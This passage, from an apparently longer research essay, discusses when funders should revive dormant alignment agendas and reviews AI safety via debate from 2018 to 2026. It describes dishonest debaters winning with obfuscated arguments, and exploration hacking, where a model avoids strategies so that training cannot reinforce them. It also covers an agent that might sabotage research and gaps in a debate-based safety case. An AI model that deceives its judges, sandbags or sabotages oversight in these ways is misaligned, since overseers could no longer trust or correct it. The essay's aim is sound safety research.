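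One pass takes the chance to 44%, just over that level. Starting immediately would have an expected net value of only $100,000. If the funder pays for a second test and starts only if the agenda passes again, the expected net value is about $745,000 before the cost of the test. The second test is therefore worth up to about $645,000. The first test is worth much less, because the agenda fails it 84% of the time. If the second would cost $200,000, the funder should pay no more than about $87,000 for the first.

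These figures suggest the following releases.

| Result so far | Chance that the agenda is workable | Money to release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger has fired | 10% | Up to $50,000 for a re-test |
| One failure | 3.6% | Enough to update the record |
| One pass | 44% | Up to $200,000 for a harder re-test by a different team |
| A pass, then a failure | 21% | Enough to update the record |
| Two passes | 84% | The $2 million, in stages |

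With a starting chance of 5%, the first test's maximum value falls to about $24,000, so the funder should look for a cheaper one or wait. A deadline has a larger effect. If there is a 50% chance that the results will come too late, the break-even level rises to 83%, which the chance after two passes only just exceeds, so hardly any re-test is worth paying for.

The US drug programme released its money in a similar way. According to a factsheet from NCATS, the government centre that ran it, some grants first paid for studies of whether the new use was feasible, and then paid for a trial in patients only if the researchers met specific milestones.

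The bar for restarting should be higher than the bar for stopping, partly because of the hysteresis described earlier. A funder who restarts an agenda has to pay the whole $2 million. Once a team has spent $1.2 million, only $800,000 remains, and continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 0.8/4.8, or about 17%. At 30%, this team should continue, but nobody should start the same work from scratch.

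Testing many dormant agendas also produces more false positives, so two passes are a sensible minimum for restarting.

A team that always says it needs "only another $200,000" would never meet the threshold for stopping, so someone outside the team should estimate the remaining cost at each stage.

### How reopening goes wrong

People may reinterpret a trigger once they know how events turned out. Suppose the trigger for a project like Foghorn requires hydrogen below $1 a kilogram and carbon capture below $350 a tonne. Hydrogen reaches 95 cents, capture is still at $500, and an enthusiast argues that hydrogen was the condition that really mattered. A common sign of this is a proposal that paraphrases the trigger instead of quoting it. There can be good reasons to change a trigger, but then someone should write the new version, date it and have an outsider approve it before anyone runs the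 test.

When an agenda is renamed, people searching for the new name can miss its known failures. For example, someone who searches only for "assistance games" could miss Carey's objection, because the paper's title uses the old name, CIRL. If a proposal cites nothing from before the name change, or lists no known failures, the funder should ask for both. The proposal should also explain what has changed since each failure.

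An easy task can produce an impressive demonstration that tells the team almost nothing about whether the agenda is workable. A CIRL assistant whose list of possible goals includes the person's true goal will usually obey a shutdown instruction, so a video of it obeying shows little about the binding constraint. If 95% of workable agendas and 80% of unworkable ones would pass, a pass raises the chance that the agenda is workable from 10% to only about 12%. The team can check whether a task is too easy by giving it to a crude method that ought to fail and seeing whether that method passes too.

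Advocates who act as the only judges cause a similar problem even when they are honest, because they know what the method was supposed to do and can excuse a near miss. If they would pass 90% of workable agendas and 50% of unworkable ones, their approval raises the probability that an agenda is workable from 10% to only about 17%. The funder can check whether the judges' names appear on the agenda's papers, and ask when these judges last rejected something they had hoped would work.

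Finally, a trigger can fire while nobody is watching. The $10,000 price trigger for the factored cognition experiment would have fired within about three months, but a team that checked prices every two years could have missed it for most of two years. On average, such a team learns of a change a year late. If there is a 10% chance each year that the deadline arrives, that delay reduces the agenda's chance of being in time by a tenth. The usual signs that nobody is watching are a review date that has passed with no entry beside it and a named person who has moved to another job. A funder with several dormant agendas can email every named person each January and replace anyone who doesn't answer within a month.

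## The procedure applied to AI safety via debate, 2018 to 2026

Debate has a better-documented history than most alignment agendas. Three researchers proposed it in 2018, a colleague found a serious flaw by 2020, and others have since returned to it with stronger models and new theory.

### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. They take turns, and each can attack what the other has said. A judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training rewards the winner, so both systems learn to do whatever wins.

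Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about whether a 10,000-line program leaks passwords. Alice says it doesn't, and Bob says that line 212 writes them to a log file. The judge could never read the whole program but can read line 212, so Bob wins if the line does what he says and loses if it doesn't.

Debate is supposed to encourage honesty because a false answer must depend on at least one false claim. An opponent can point to that claim, and the liar then has to defend it with further claims, at least one of which is also false. After enough rounds, the disagreement comes down to something the judge can check, so a debater who expects this has no reason to lie.

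The judge follows only one of the many lines of argument the debaters could have pursued. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the board game Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though nobody played the alternatives.

The 2018 paper also argued mathematically that a judge with one AI adviser can settle questions whose answers are quick to check once somebody supplies a proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, as long as the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the argument. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force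 a win in a complicated game with a limited number of moves. There may be no short proof that the first player can, because the answer depends on every possible reply, but in a debate the opponent can pick the reply that tests the claim hardest.

### Why the work slowed

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate with people in place of AI systems. He described her experiments in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Human debaters argued about physics problems in front of a human judge who didn't know the answers. When Barnes found a way for a liar to win, she changed the rules to prevent it and tried again, until she found one she couldn't prevent.

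In a December 2020 post, Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater could present a long, complicated argument that sounded right but had a flaw neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater could reply that anyone who really knew of a mistake would be able to point to it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with one of Barnes's examples, prime numbers. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two different 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these million claims is false. Bob can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but not which range contains the factor, and no known method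 could find that out in a reasonable time. If he challenges a range at random, he will almost certainly choose one where Alice is telling the truth.

The 2018 theory missed this because it gave the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw.

Debate probably never went completely dormant, though the next published experiments came out in April 2022, about 16 months after Barnes's post, and the recent papers on debate cite no debate study from 2021. Companies may have done private work during that gap. Irving had moved to DeepMind, where he continued the theoretical work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, first published in November 2023) gave a set of debate rules under which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. The rules work for a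 fairly limited class of problems.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The 2022 experiments were discouraging. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text.

Later studies hid the text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Human judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker models acting as judges from 48% without help to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%.

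Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) then had weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks where the judge could see the whole problem, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the earlier experiments, with little or none on some tasks. The earlier gains therefore seem to have come partly from debaters showing the judge evidence that the experimenters had hidden.

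This matters for safety because the hard case is usually one where the judge has all the information but can't understand it, like the reader of the 10,000-line program. Consultancy is also an unfairly weak comparison when the experimenters force the adviser to defend an answer it believes is wrong.

### What prover-estimator debate proves

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced a protocol aimed at obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, so he doesn't have to find a false one. Alice can dispute one of his estimates, which becomes the subject of the next round.

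Suppose Alice's argument needs 100 subclaims to be true, but one is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't gain by disputing an estimate without knowing which subclaim is false. But Bob's estimates imply that about one is false, so the judge has no reason to accept her conclusion.

Even if all 100 claims are true, Bob might say 99% for each. Alice may be unable to show that such a small difference is an error, even though it is enough to defeat her argument. The proof therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities don't change its conclusion. According to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because an unstable argument gives the judge no answer instead of a wrong one.

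For stable arguments, the theory shows that debaters with similar computing power do best by being honest. This holds on average across many questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Bob's best strategy can also depend in complicated ways on how Alice cheats, which may make that strategy hard to learn.

In a comment on the announcement, Barnes wrote that the technical work had impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She was more excited about work that combines experiments with theory than about theory alone.

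### The safety case sketch and its gaps

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent works in an isolated datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The company would have to defend four claims:

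1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in nearly all cases.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because debate training continues.
4. The errors that remain are too few to cause serious harm.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. The chance of at least 20 bad actions is about 0.3%, but the chance of at least 12 is about 30%. The company would therefore have to show that 12 well-chosen bad actions couldn't ruin the research. It would also have to prevent separate runs from coordinating.

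Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. One major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Nobody can reliably rule this out.

There is also no evidence yet that the arguments in real AI research are stable, and human judges may repeatedly make the same mistakes. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising, may be hard to put into an argument. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the change.

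Even with these gaps filled, the sketch would cover only settings where a few errors are tolerable. If a single action could cause a catastrophe, correcting the agent afterwards would be too late.

### New results in 2026

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simple form of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. One model proposes an answer, the same model acts as a critic and agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the version without a critic, only the proposer argues, in favour of its own answer. The score runs from 0 to 100 and weights recognising correct and incorrect answers equally.

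| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In both of those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked answers themselves less often when they had a critic. In the transcripts the team reviewed, gpt-oss-20B verified the answer in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a team could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

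Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three pairs that benefited, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. This result applies to judging finished answers, but rebuttals might still be useful in training.

Some large-scale training for mathematical reasoning already has one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism, so one-round debate is partly in use. The long exchanges in the 2018 argument have not been adopted in the same way.

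*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that people and AI judges respond differently to debate. It reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, all about scientific and technological discoveries. Elasky and colleagues did find improvements with AI judges, perhaps because a model can check code or a puzzle more easily than a scientific claim. The safety case sketch uses a model to simulate human judges, so a difference between how people and models respond could undermine it.

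*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. In a version of its example, Alice says that a claim is true because most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it, and that 66 do. If her conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of those 66 must be incorrect or fail to support the claim. Bob then has about a one in four chance of catching her if he picks one of the 66 at random and the debate moves on to that paper, even if he doesn't know which papers are bad.

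If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. Under the new rules, Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to a single bad paper, and she loses immediately.

A paper's correctness may itself depend on many subclaims, so the debate continues through several levels. If Bob's chance is at least one in four at each of five levels, he has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of catching a false answer in each debate. About 3,100 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

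This improves on prover-estimator debate because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every individual question. Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive, since it fails if any one of her million ranges contains a factor. The drawback is that an honest debater whose correct argument needs a million steps would also lose.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it can only ask human judges questions and see their answers. So better rules alone won't extend debate to sensitive arguments. That would require finding a way to use knowledge of how people reach their judgements, or making some other assumption.

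A correct verdict may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can influence a judge by how they select and frame true evidence, even when the judge reaches the right answer.

### Irving's assessment and Resolution

Tom Reed recorded the 80,000 Hours interview with Irving on 29 June 2026. Irving said that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays and the exchange falls apart after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours. He also said that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that they threaten any method that uses AI systems to help supervise stronger ones.

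The protocol from Li and colleagues came out after the interview. It probably wouldn't change his answer much, because it covers the same class of arguments as the 2025 protocol he helped write.

Irving has since left the UK AI Security Institute, where he was chief scientist, and co-founded Resolution, a non-profit briefly called Sequent. It plans to work on scalable oversight, complexity theory, learning theory, agent foundations, philosophy, and the personas that models adopt. Irving has announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In its founding post, Resolution argues that alignment has no large organisation focused on theory. Irving therefore stands to benefit from the view that important theoretical problems remain unsolved, but he is also describing the weaknesses of an idea he helped to invent.

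### Which constraint was binding, and which triggers fired

In 2020 debate had two plausible obstacles: models were too weak to debate, and a liar could win with an obfuscated argument. Barnes's human debaters could already argue well, and the liar still won, so better models alone wouldn't have made debate work. A good record in December 2020 would have listed obfuscated arguments as the binding constraint and weak models as a further obstacle to training.

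| Change | When | Has the trigger fired? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models argue well enough to help a judge | 2024 to 2026 | Yes for a single critique, no for long exchanges |
| Theory deals with obfuscated arguments | 2025 and 2026 | Only for stable arguments |
| Developers need formal safety arguments | By 2025 | Yes: Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to safety cases or similar documents |
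| Someone shows that real research arguments are mostly stable | No date | No |
| Someone can rule out exploration hacking | No date | No |

These changes justified a return to theory and small experiments, which is roughly what happened, but not yet the cost of training a leading model through long debates. To decide whether to pay for that training, a funder could use three measurements, each aimed at a remaining obstacle and given a proposed threshold.

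| Obstacle | Measurement | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long exchanges fall apart | A judge's accuracy on 400 questions with known answers, after ten turns each and after a single critique | At least 10 percentage points higher after ten turns |
| Obfuscated arguments | Verdicts on 200 long arguments with a planted flaw that neither debater can find, and on 200 correct arguments of similar length | The judge rejects at least 90% of the flawed ones and accepts at least 80% of the correct ones |
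| Unstable arguments | Bob's chance of catching a false conclusion at each level, in 50 arguments from real AI research | At least one in four for more than half of them |

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, accuracy stayed level only because the rebuttals hardly mattered, so the test of long exchanges requires accuracy to improve. If the two verdicts differ on a quarter of the 400 questions, chance could move the result by about 5 points either way, so a 10-point gain would be fairly clear evidence of improvement.

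A test for obfuscated arguments must include correct arguments as well as flawed ones, because a judge who distrusts every long argument would reject all the flawed ones. A third party should plant the flaws and keep only those that both debaters miss when asked separately. Stronger models will find more of these flaws, so someone has to prepare harder ones before each test.

The stability measurement needs no new model, and a team could start it this month. The result matters because five levels take about 3,100 debates if Bob's chance is one in four, but about 300,000 if it is one in ten.

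A named person who hasn't published a debate protocol should run all three tests by 1 April 2027, then every six months and after each major model release. If all three thresholds are met, the funder should pay for a small training run, which could also be used to look for exploration hacking. If only the first is met, debaters have become better at arguing, but this may include dishonest debaters.

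### Would an earlier or later return have been better?

Returning to the theory earlier would probably have been better. The first protocol for debaters with limited computing power came nearly three years after Barnes's post, though it didn't depend on better language models. The sensitivity measure that Li and colleagues use had been published by 2016. At the rates given earlier for a small funded group, three people would have cost $1.5 million to $2.7 million over those three years.

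The timing looks about right for experiments with language models. In 2021, models would probably have argued too badly for the experiments to teach researchers much. Waiting until 2026 would have given researchers better models, but they might have had to discover on their own that hiding the text from the judge inflates debate's advantage. Some of the earlier software also remained useful, since Elasky and colleagues built on debate code that Samuel Arnesen had written for a previous project at New York University.

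The strongest argument for returning to theory later is that AI systems can now do much of the proving. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments, but he also thinks the creative part is finding the right definitions. Stability, for example, is a definition that someone had to find before the proving could begin.

No one can know whether three theorists would have found it in 2021. Irving says he himself didn't fully understand obfuscated arguments until a couple of years ago. He was also working on language models at DeepMind in those years, and no one can tell what that work would have lost if he had spent the time on debate. No one knows yet whether AI systems trained by debate would learn to obfuscate as Barnes's human debaters did, which Buhl and colleagues list as an open question.
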